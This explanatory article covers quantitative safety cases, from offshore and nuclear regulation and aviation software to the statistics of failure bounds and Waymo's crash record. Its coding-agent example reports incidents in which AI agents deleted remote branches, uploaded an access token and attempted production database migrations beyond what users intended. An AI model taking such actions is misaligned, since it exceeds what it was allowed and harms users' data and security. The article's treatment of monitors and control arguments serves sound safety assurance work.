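# Quantitative safety cases for deployed AI systems

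## What a numerical safety case claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases, which a regulator must approve before granting a licence. In a quantitative safety case, the developer argues that the probability or rate of a defined failure does not exceed a specific number, called the failure bound. Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and governments have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

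*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Britain's Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in November 1992, according to an evaluation of them by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The regulations grew out of Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the disaster. According to HSE's guidance on the later 2005 regulations, the inquiry's central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should prepare a safety case and submit it for acceptance.

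*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts safety cases with the older approach, in which assurance meant compliance with specific design rules. Compliance doesn't show that the rules were good enough. Whoever writes a safety case has to argue that the system itself is safe, and the reviewer presumes it is unsafe until convinced by the argument. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, from a defence standard, also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

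### A coding agent as an example

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common scheme of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. An argument is a rule for inferring a claim from evidence or from smaller claims.

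Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on an engineer's behalf. The failures to worry about are fairly mundane. In an engineering post of March 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed some incidents from its internal log in which an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, or attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributed all of them to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user had not intended.

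The company plans a pilot of one million queries. Its top claim might be that the probability of the agent irrecoverably destroying or exposing a customer's data during the pilot is at most 1%. This is a per-deployment bound because it covers the whole pilot rather than a single query. The 1% is also the acceptance criterion, the highest risk at which the company allows the deployment, and the company must set it before seeing any test results.

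For data to be lost, the agent must attempt a destructive action, and then either the monitor must miss it or the response must come too late. A monitor is a system that inspects a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and blocks them or raises an alert. The recovery procedure is the set of steps that stop, contain or reverse a failure after detection. The top claim therefore splits into smaller ones about how rare the attempts are, how many of them the monitor catches, and how often the recovery procedure works in time. The evidence might be logs from test tasks in copied repositories, the monitor's results on destructive commands issued by testers, and timed drills in which engineers revoked a token or restored a database from backup.

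All of that evidence comes from tests, but the claim is about the pilot, so the company must assume that the failure probabilities in the pilot are no higher than those it measured in the tests. This transport assumption is plausible only if the test tasks resemble the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and situations that the agent meets in use. A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. For example, the test repositories may have contained no live credentials. In that case the agent could not have leaked a token in testing, and the clean logs are little evidence about whether it would leak one in the pilot.

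A numerical safety case also needs to specify which deployments it covers. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic made a classifier the default check on each tool call (each command or other action that the agent requests) for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Enterprise customers and API users still had to switch it on. A safety case that relies on such a classifier does not cover customers who run the agent without it.

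### The first proposals for frontier AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines the developer's task as showing that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment window is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. The developer first describes the models, software and staff involved, and the setting in which they will operate. The developer then breaks down "no catastrophe" into concrete outcomes, such as the model's weights never leaving the server, and assesses each subsystem separately before assessing how they interact. The developer can assign each claim a probability and combine these into an overall estimate, though Clymer and colleagues treat this step as optional.

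They also sort arguments by what each relies on to show that the system is safe. An inability argument relies on the system being unable to cause the harm even without restrictions. A control argument relies on the restrictions, a trustworthiness argument on the system behaving well consistently even though it could do harm, and a deference argument on the judgement of a credible AI adviser. The coding-agent case is mostly a control argument, since the agent can clearly delete a branch.

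Buhl and colleagues followed in October 2024 with a guide to the components of a safety case: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Under their sample objective, which is far stricter than 0.1%, the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below 10^-7 per year. They expected early safety cases to use qualitative objectives or proxies such as capability thresholds instead, with direct measurements of risk coming later. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, tied the method to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary pledges by AI companies.

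There are good reasons to be cautious about safety cases in general. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, and that critics think they give false assurance. Clymer and colleagues worry that the author of a safety case will leave out an important threat and that the reviewer will not notice. They propose that a separate team of experts write a "risk case" against the deployment, which evaluators would read alongside the safety case. Lee and colleagues point out further problems specific to AI: developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, evaluators often have no stable ground truth to score against, and an outside supplier may update the underlying model without the system's owner having any say.

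Clymer and colleagues describe two ways testing can mislead, and the difference between them matters most for the numbers. Black swans are inputs so rare that evaluators never sample them, yet common enough to turn up in use. Distribution shift means that the deployment differs from the test, for instance because users collectively put more effort into breaking the safeguards than the evaluators did. A larger sample helps with black swans but not with distribution shift, and evaluators can use elementary statistics to calculate how large a sample they need for black swans.

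### Failure probability, confidence and belief

The statement "the agent fails on fewer than 3 queries in 10,000, with 95% confidence" contains two different kinds of number, a bound on the failure rate and a confidence level. A decision-maker needs a third number before acting on the statement.

The failure probability is the long-run share of queries on which the agent fails. Nobody observes it directly. It depends on both the system and its operational profile, so it can change when the users change, even if the model stays the same.

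The confidence level describes the statistical procedure. If many companies tested many agents this way, at least 95% of the bounds they obtained would be correct. This does not mean that this particular agent has a 95% probability of meeting its bound. Calculating that probability would also require a prior view of how good such agents tend to be.

A numerical safety case also involves a degree of belief that the whole argument is sound. This covers everything the statistical calculation assumes but does not test, including that the graders recognised failures, that the trials were independent, and that the transport assumption holds. An engineer who finds that the test software recorded crashed runs as passes should stop trusting the argument, even though the calculation still yields 95%. This degree of belief is itself difficult to quantify.

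### The bound from trials without a failure

Let p be the failure probability in a single trial, and suppose that the trials are independent and p is the same in all of them. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run of n trials would be very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has a chance of exactly 5%:

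(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. With 10,000 clean trials, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* presents it as the method regulators require when no patient in a trial suffered a particular side effect, since the risk may still be above zero. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the numerator rises from 3 to 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact expression over the rule of three because it can be used with different confidence levels.

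An agent needs a true failure probability well below the bound to pass such a test reliably. Even at a tenth of the bound, it has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in the n trials.

Repeated testing can also invalidate the guarantee. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 queries. It has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, in which case the tester would wrongly report that the rate is below a bound just under 1 in 1,000. A 95% confidence level allows for this error. But if a company runs the test twenty times, making ineffective tweaks between runs, it has a 64% chance of at least one clean run. If it reports only that run, the bound no longer has 95% confidence.

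When some of the trials fail, the usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) dates to 1934. Say that x of the n trials failed. The upper limit U is the failure probability at which x or fewer failures would have a chance of only α/2. The lower limit L is the failure probability at which x or more failures would have that chance. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) gives the two equations:

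Σ C(n, j) · U^j · (1 − U)^(n − j) = α/2, summed over j from 0 to x

Σ C(n, j) · L^j · (1 − L)^(n − j) = α/2, summed over j from x to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n, and α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Software solves the equations using the beta distribution. For x between 0 and n, L is the α/2 quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and U is the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). One failure in 1,000 trials gives an interval from about 0.000025 to 0.0056.

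A safety case usually needs only the upper limit, so the tester can assign the whole 5% to that side by replacing α/2 with α in the first equation. When x = 0, the equation reduces to the formula for failure-free trials. The 95% upper bound is about 3/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three.

The method is conservative because its real coverage never falls below the stated level and can be well above it. Some regulatory authorities insist on exact intervals of this kind for that reason. The intervals are wider as a result, or need a larger sample to reach the same width. For a safety case, an interval that is too wide is at least better than one that is too narrow.

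### From one query to a deployment

The pilot has one million queries, and the company wants the probability of even one failure to be at most 1%. That probability is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual queries, 1,000,000 × p, whether or not failures are independent (the union bound). So the company needs p to be at most 0.01/1,000,000, or 10^-8. Setting 3/n equal to 10^-8 gives n = 300 million trials, all without a failure.

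A deployment of M queries with a permitted failure probability δ requires about 3M/δ trials without a failure. At δ = 1%, that is 300 trials for every query in the deployment, or 300 million trials for a deployment of a million queries. If each trial of a coding agent takes ten minutes, running a thousand agents in parallel would take nearly six years. A single failure during testing raises the requirement to about 470 million trials.

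By the same calculation, the failure probability could still be 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean trials, which would mean 300 failures over the pilot. The thresholds in the 2024 proposals are also hard to verify by direct testing. A 0.1% limit for one deployment window would take 3,000 clean windows, and a limit of 10^-7 a year would take 30 million clean years. Engineers of reactor and flight software faced this problem long before AI developers did.

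### Evaluation, monitor and recovery in one formula

The company's claim did not require that the agent never attempt anything destructive. It required that no attempt end in lasting harm, and this leaves room for the monitor and the recovery procedure. A short formula joins them to the results of evaluation:

expected harms = N·q·[(1 − r) + r·s]

N is the number of tasks and q is the rate of hazardous actions per task. The monitor's recall, r, is the share of hazardous actions that it detects, and s is the chance that the response to a detection comes too late. Inside the bracket, 1 − r is the share of hazardous actions that the monitor misses, and r·s is the share that it detects but nobody stops in time. The formula counts every missed action as a harm, which is pessimistic because some would do no damage.

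Suppose that after the pilot the company plans a full release with N = 10^7 tasks, and that q = 10^-5, r = 0.95 and s = 0.1. On average, the agent then takes 100 hazardous actions, of which the monitor catches 95 and misses 5. The response comes too late for 9.5 of the 95 caught, so the expected number of harms is 5 + 9.5 = 14.5.

Slow responses account for most of that total. Even a perfect monitor would leave 10 harms, while halving s to 0.05 with the current monitor would leave 9.75. A team that looked only at recall would probably have worked on improving the monitor rather than speeding up responses.

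Different evidence informs each term, and the amounts differ enormously. The last column applies the failure-free formula at 95% confidence.

| Term | Value | Evidence that informs it | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10^7 | Usage forecasts, or a cap that the company enforces | none |
| q | 10^-5 | Evaluations on tasks that match the operational profile | about 300,000 tasks without a hazardous action |
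| r | 0.95 | Staged hazardous actions that testers put before the monitor | 59 detections without a miss |
| s | 0.1 | Timed drills of the recovery procedure | 29 responses in time |

Testers get the small numbers for r and s by staging hazards, and the staged hazards have to resemble the real ones. A command that wipes a disk is easy to flag, but deleting a branch after a misread instruction looks much like ordinary work. If a monitor caught 99% of blatant actions but only 60% of subtle ones, and half of the real ones were subtle, its recall in use would be about 0.8, and the expected harms would roughly double to 28. Likewise, s has to describe responses to the alerts that come up in practice, including those at night, and not only responses during an announced drill. The chances of error in the three bounds also add up, so 95% confidence in each guarantees the company only 85% confidence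 that all three hold.

The probability of at least one harm is never greater than the expected number of harms, so a company that wants a 1% bound on that probability for the full release can aim for 0.01 expected harms. With r and s as before, q must then be about 7 × 10^-9, and direct testing would take about 430 million clean tasks. Without any monitor or recovery procedure it would take 3 billion, so the two safeguards together reduce the number of test tasks needed by a factor of about seven.

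## Reactor and flight software, and the limits of testing

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast of England, has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down when something goes wrong. The primary system runs on software, and the secondary system is hard-wired. Because these systems rarely have to act, engineers state their reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system does nothing when it is needed.

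The two systems together needed a probability of failure on demand of 10^-7, as Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Nobody claimed anything close to that for the software. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, gives the requirement as 10^-3 for the primary system and 10^-4 for the secondary. Multiplying these gives the correct figure for the pair, 10^-7, only if the two systems fail independently.

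The claim for the software was modest because the software was complicated. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) puts it at about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults. The British Computer Society made the same complaint in an open letter to the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator. The Independent reported the society's view that the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable.

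According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in 1989 that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system only against the "less unlikely" ones. Simple arithmetic can justify such a division. Suppose a fault occurs once a year and both systems guard against it. If the probability that both fail is 10^-7, the plant suffers an unprotected fault of this kind at a rate of 10^-7 a year. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone achieves the same rate with a failure probability of 10^-3, since 10^-4 × 10^-3 is also 10^-7.

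The secondary system's simplicity also makes it easier to argue about. Littlewood and Rushby treat it as "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no design faults. The pair can fail through a design fault only if the secondary is imperfect, and the pessimistic assumption is that an imperfect secondary fails whenever the primary does. The probability that the pair fails is then at most the primary's failure probability times the probability that the secondary is imperfect. If the primary's failure probability is 10^-3 and the secondary has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10^-5. That is a hundred times weaker than 10^-7, but it doesn't require the two systems to fail independently.

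### Five thousand simulated demands

A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until someone corrects the fault. Testers still need probabilities because they don't know which inputs the plant will produce next or which untried inputs would cause a failure. Kuball (2024), in slides for EDF Energy, gives the conditions for a statistical test. The testers draw demands at random from a model of the operational profile, no test influences another, and a checker, called an oracle, detects every failure.

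If a system handles n test demands without a failure, the upper bound on its probability of failure per demand is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence, so a bound of 10^-3 takes about 4,600 demands. Each test of the Sizewell B system took about five minutes, which limits how low a bound testing can establish in practice.

| Bound at 99% confidence | Failure-free demands | Time on one test rig |
|---|---|---|
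| 10^-3 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 10^-4 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 10^-5 | 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| 10^-7 | 46 million | 440 years |

Engineers tested the final version of the primary system on 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim that its probability of failure per demand was no more than 10^-3. If a system handles that many demands without a failure, the upper bound on this probability is 9.2 × 10^-4 at 99% confidence, slightly better than required. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues thought that 10^-4 was feasible for a protection system "at considerable expense", but that targets orders of magnitude stricter were infeasible.

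Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that testers can now run very large campaigns on emulators. But if the oracle doesn't detect some kind of failure, or the simulator produces the wrong mix of demands, additional tests will repeat the same error.

The test result did not settle the licensing decision. The inspectorate did not regard any numerical demonstration of a software-based safety system's reliability as definitive, whether by prediction or by testing. It asked for several separate lines of argument, including compliance with standards, tracing of every design feature back to a requirement, and an independent examination of the finished product. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, found that the reliability claims were limited by the rates assessors had assigned to common-cause failures, not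 by component failures.

Littlewood and Strigini note with some dismay that a later reactor design, the proposed UK EPR, needed a protection system with an even lower failure probability, 10^-9 on demand. After the Office for Nuclear Regulation raised significant concerns about the design's control architecture, the designers responded by lowering the reliability claims for the computer-based systems and adding a safety system without computers, much as at Sizewell B.

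### 10^-9 failures per hour

Aviation has long used a stricter limit, usually fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation for civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't absurd, since it corresponds to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement formally excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no good reason to exempt software where engineers quantify the other risks.

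Showing that a failure rate is no higher than 10^-9 per hour, at 99% confidence, takes 4.6 billion hours of failure-free running, or more than 500,000 years on one machine. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made the same point in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using the example of a ten-hour flight. If the probability of failure during the flight is 10^-9, the mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours. A tester running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

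Both pairs of authors considered whether debugging offers a shortcut. In reliability growth modelling, developers correct faults as they find them and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. This works reasonably well for modest targets, but the faults that cause the most failures turn up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

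Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a curve for a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after one correction to 0.0008 after six. At ten inputs a second, a failure probability of 10^-9 over ten hours means about 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. Under their model, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The calculation assumes that every correction works. A bad correction can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and the only way to rule that out by testing is another long run without failures.

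Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy could not close the gap either, because at these reliability levels no feasible test can show that separately written versions fail independently.

The software may still have been good. Littlewood and colleagues mention software that ran in hundreds of aircraft for years without a failure. But that record accumulates after the regulator has decided, and is only weak evidence about the next system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, go further, saying that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves, as in the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

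For a numerical safety case, this record suggests that careful engineering can achieve far more than testing can demonstrate. It also means that the software could have passed every test against its requirements without revealing the causes of the accidents. The Ariane 5 rocket failed in a similar way. Its engineers reused software that had worked for years under Ariane 4's operational profile, but the new rocket met launch conditions that the software was not designed for.

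### The even-chance result

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation to a confidence level because it gives a probability for the system being tested. Before the test, the assessor states a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test result.

Let λ be the failure rate per hour. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀). Suppose that the assessor knows nothing useful and treats all values of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the updated distribution of λ has density t₀·e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over this distribution gives

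P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a system that has run 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. It has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe that many.

Replacing the flat prior with another common representation of ignorance, with density proportional to 1/√λ, raises the 50% chance to 71%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the choice of prior can be disputed, but no reasonable prior representing ignorance makes up a difference of several orders of magnitude. In their example, an assessor who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially believe that before the test starts.

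### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strong prior beliefs are therefore unavoidable at high reliability. Few engineers can defend a complete distribution over failure rates, but they might be able to defend one statement about it. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only that partial knowledge, finds the prior consistent with it that makes the system look worst, and reports the resulting bound. Littlewood and Rushby apply the same principle to their two-channel system, where a conservative bound needs estimates of three parameters instead of a full joint distribution. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

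Suppose a protection system must have a failure probability of at most 10^-3 on demand. After reviewing the design, the assessors are 90% sure that the failure probability is no higher than 10^-4. They decline to say how their belief is distributed below that value, or where the other 10% lies. The system then handles 4,600 test demands without a failure.

The worst prior makes the good possibilities as hard as it can to reconcile with the clean run, and the bad ones as easy. It puts the whole 90% at exactly 10^-4, the least reliable value that the assessors' statement allows. It puts the remaining 10% just above 10^-3, where the system violates the requirement but is most likely to get through the test undetected. A system at 10^-4 passes all 4,600 demands with probability 0.63, and one just above 10^-3 passes with probability 0.01. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the requirement holds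 is at least

(0.9 × 0.63) / (0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.998

Every other prior that fits the assessors' statement gives a higher figure. It is easy to show how the result depends on the 90%.

| Prior belief that the failure probability is at most 10^-4 | Belief that it is at most 10^-3, after 4,600 clean demands | Clean demands needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5% | 7,500 |
| 50% | 98.4% | 5,100 |
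| 90% | 99.8% | 2,700 |

The 90% itself needs a justification, which might come from the development method's record. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the assessor initially knew nothing about its success rate, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But a system counts as a success here only if its failure probability is at most 10^-4, and showing that for even one of the eight at 99% confidence would take 46,000 failure-free demands. The new system must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no measure of similarity between software projects. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting the relevant statistics, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program turned out to be false.

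A defender of the method can reply that everyone needs a prior, and that even someone using an ordinary confidence bound assumes one, without stating it, when deciding what to do. Conservative inference at least puts the assumption into a single number that a reviewer can challenge and vary. This is a good reply at 10^-3, because a sceptic whose prior is 10% instead of 90% needs only about 5,000 more test demands to reach the same conclusion, which is 17 days on the Sizewell B test rig.

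Combining prior belief with operating experience does not work for claims of 10^-9 failures per hour. Suppose assessors have some confidence that the failure rate is at most 10^-10 per hour, and the system then runs for 1,000 hours without a failure. The run shifts the odds in favour of the 10^-9 claim by less than one part in a million, so their final confidence is almost exactly what it was before the run. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the belief the assessors stated. If they state only that they believe the rate is at most 10^-4, no amount of testing can support a claim of 10^-5, because a prior that gives no probability to rates below 10^-5 would still fit their stated belief.

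### Neural networks on vehicles

The 1998 study group advised against neural networks in high-integrity systems because their behaviour can be unpredictable and their recommendations hard to validate. In 2022, however, Dong, Huang and colleagues proposed a reliability model for classifiers, networks that assign a label to an input such as a camera image, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. The model estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input from the operational profile.

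Neural networks add a complication that reactor software doesn't have in the same form. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can flip the label, so a correct answer on one test image says little about its near neighbours. Dong and colleagues therefore assess small regions of the input space rather than single points. They divide the space into cells small enough for every input in a cell to share one correct label. For each cell they estimate how often the system will meet it in use and what share of its inputs the classifier gets wrong, and then they add up the products:

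P(mislabelling) = Σ (probability of cell i in use) × (share of cell i mislabelled)

Suppose 99% of inputs fall in cells with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1% fall in cells with an error rate of 5%. The overall failure probability is about 6 in 10,000, and five-sixths of it comes from the rare cells. If those cells receive 2% of inputs instead of 1%, the failure probability nearly doubles. An error in the estimated operational profile can therefore matter more than an error in the classifier's measured accuracy.

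Dong and colleagues tried the model on benchmark datasets, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. A wrong label does not necessarily cause an accident, so they start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and use fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident, to work out how reliable the classifier has to be. An earlier Bayesian method for whole vehicles required prior knowledge but did not specify where to find it, and they present their estimates as one source. This partly answers the objection about unjustified priors, although the estimate of the operational profile now needs its own justification.

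Their model depends on each cell having a single correct label, which the assessor can take from a known example nearby. That assumption fails for a coding agent, because many different commands may be acceptable responses to the same request, and two commands that differ by one character can have entirely different effects.

### How much risk is tolerable

A regulator can use a failure bound only with an acceptance criterion, and British safety law provides a numerical one. Employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Sizewell B public inquiry prompted regulators to clarify what this meant, and they divided risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable, and an operator cannot justify them except in extraordinary circumstances. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. For risks in the middle band, the operator must keep reducing the risk until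 the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

HSE set the upper limit at an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It put the boundary of the broadly acceptable band at 1 in a million a year.

An analyst can compare a failure bound with these limits by multiplying the frequency and probabilities along the chain of events. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, its only protection system fails with probability 10^-3, and a failure would kill a particular neighbour with probability 1%. The neighbour's risk is then 1 in 100,000 a year. This is in the middle band, so the operator has met the limit but must still look for further reductions. With a joint failure probability of 10^-7, the risk would be 1 in a billion, far inside the acceptable band. The inspectorate also encouraged analysts to work backwards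 from a tolerable plant risk to the minimum reliability the software needs.

The duty to keep reducing risk is harder to apply to software. An operator has to weigh the cost of a further measure against the risk it removes, but according to Littlewood and colleagues, nobody could quantify how much an additional software engineering measure reduced the plant's risk. Regulators instead relied on accepted good practice and engineering judgement to decide when the developers had done enough.

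## Driverless cars, with failure rates measured on the road

In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is roughly 3 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, about 300 times the rate that aviation regulators allow for catastrophic failures. Driverless cars therefore have a much easier target than airliners, and a large fleet drives enough miles for at least some of its failure rates to be measured directly.

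In the RAND Corporation study *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles of test driving it would take to show that a driverless car is no deadlier than a human driver. The calculation is the same as for failure-free trials, with miles in place of trials. Setting 3/n equal to the human rate of 1.09 × 10^-8 deaths per mile gives n = 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

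Testing the rates of milder outcomes takes far less driving because these outcomes happen more often. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study, human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The corresponding failure-free distances are 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million miles for crashes.

Driving 275 million miles without a death shows only that the car is no worse than the human average. Showing that it is better takes much longer, unless it is better by a wide margin. Suppose the car's true death rate is 20% lower. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause 54.5 deaths on average and the driverless cars 43.6. The standard deviation of the driverless count is its square root, 6.6, so the gap of 10.9 deaths is 1.65 standard deviations, just enough for 95% confidence. Even then, the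 test would fail to show the improvement about half the time, because the actual count is about as likely to be above 43.6 as below it. An 80% chance of success takes about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety in terms of deaths and injuries. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, objects that their calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. The contributor's group asked how much driving adds to the confidence that engineers could justify beforehand, a question which conservative Bayesian inference was designed to answer. The group considers this approach more realistic, but found that strong claims are still hard to prove and depend heavily on the earlier confidence.

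### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven enough miles to apply these calculations. The company reports that by the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo bases the release of new software on a safety case, not on this record. The safety case's top-level goal is "absence of unreasonable risk". To support that goal, Waymo breaks down hazards along several dimensions, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses claims and evidence before deployment. The assessment covers the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour, and the operation of the service. Every candidate configuration goes through this process, and the safety case includes an independent analysis of whether the process is adequate.

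For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the conflict develop. This is a stricter standard than the average driver. In one set of simulations, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with the software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations cost little compared with driving hundreds of millions of miles. But they start from crashes that human drivers got into, so they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only the software would cause.

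Waymo's top-level goal, "absence of unreasonable risk", does not imply any particular crash rate. The Sizewell B engineers, by contrast, had to show a failure probability of 10^-3, and a tester could work out from that how many demands to run. Waymo uses measured crash rates afterwards to check the process that approved the software. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, described their crash comparison this way, as one stage in a "safety determination lifecycle".

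### The crash record

Driverless-car operators in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), including those with only minor damage, while human drivers report far less. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which are easier to identify in both sets of records. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

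The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo's researchers raise its injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and they weight each part of a city by how much the robotaxis drive there. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

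*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is the newest version of this comparison known to have passed peer review. It covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes. Waymo has since applied the same method to all 271.3 million miles.

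| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Waymo crashes, actual and expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 183 and 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 80 and 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 3 and 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |

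The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals are calculated from those counts by the exact method for rare events, and they treat the human benchmark as known without error. Even so, the human rate of serious crashes would be as low as the top of Waymo's interval only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison using only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of such crashes 68% below the human rate. The sample was 64 crashes in almost 50 million miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Auto Service World gives rates of 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Both rates are less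 than half of Waymo's own figures, but the 81% reduction is nearly identical to the one Waymo reports. The absolute rates evidently depend heavily on what researchers count as a crash and how they correct for unreported ones.

### Whether the average driver is the right comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) accepted the IIHS result but called human drivers far too low a standard. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a regulator might reasonably require driverless cars to do more than beat that average.

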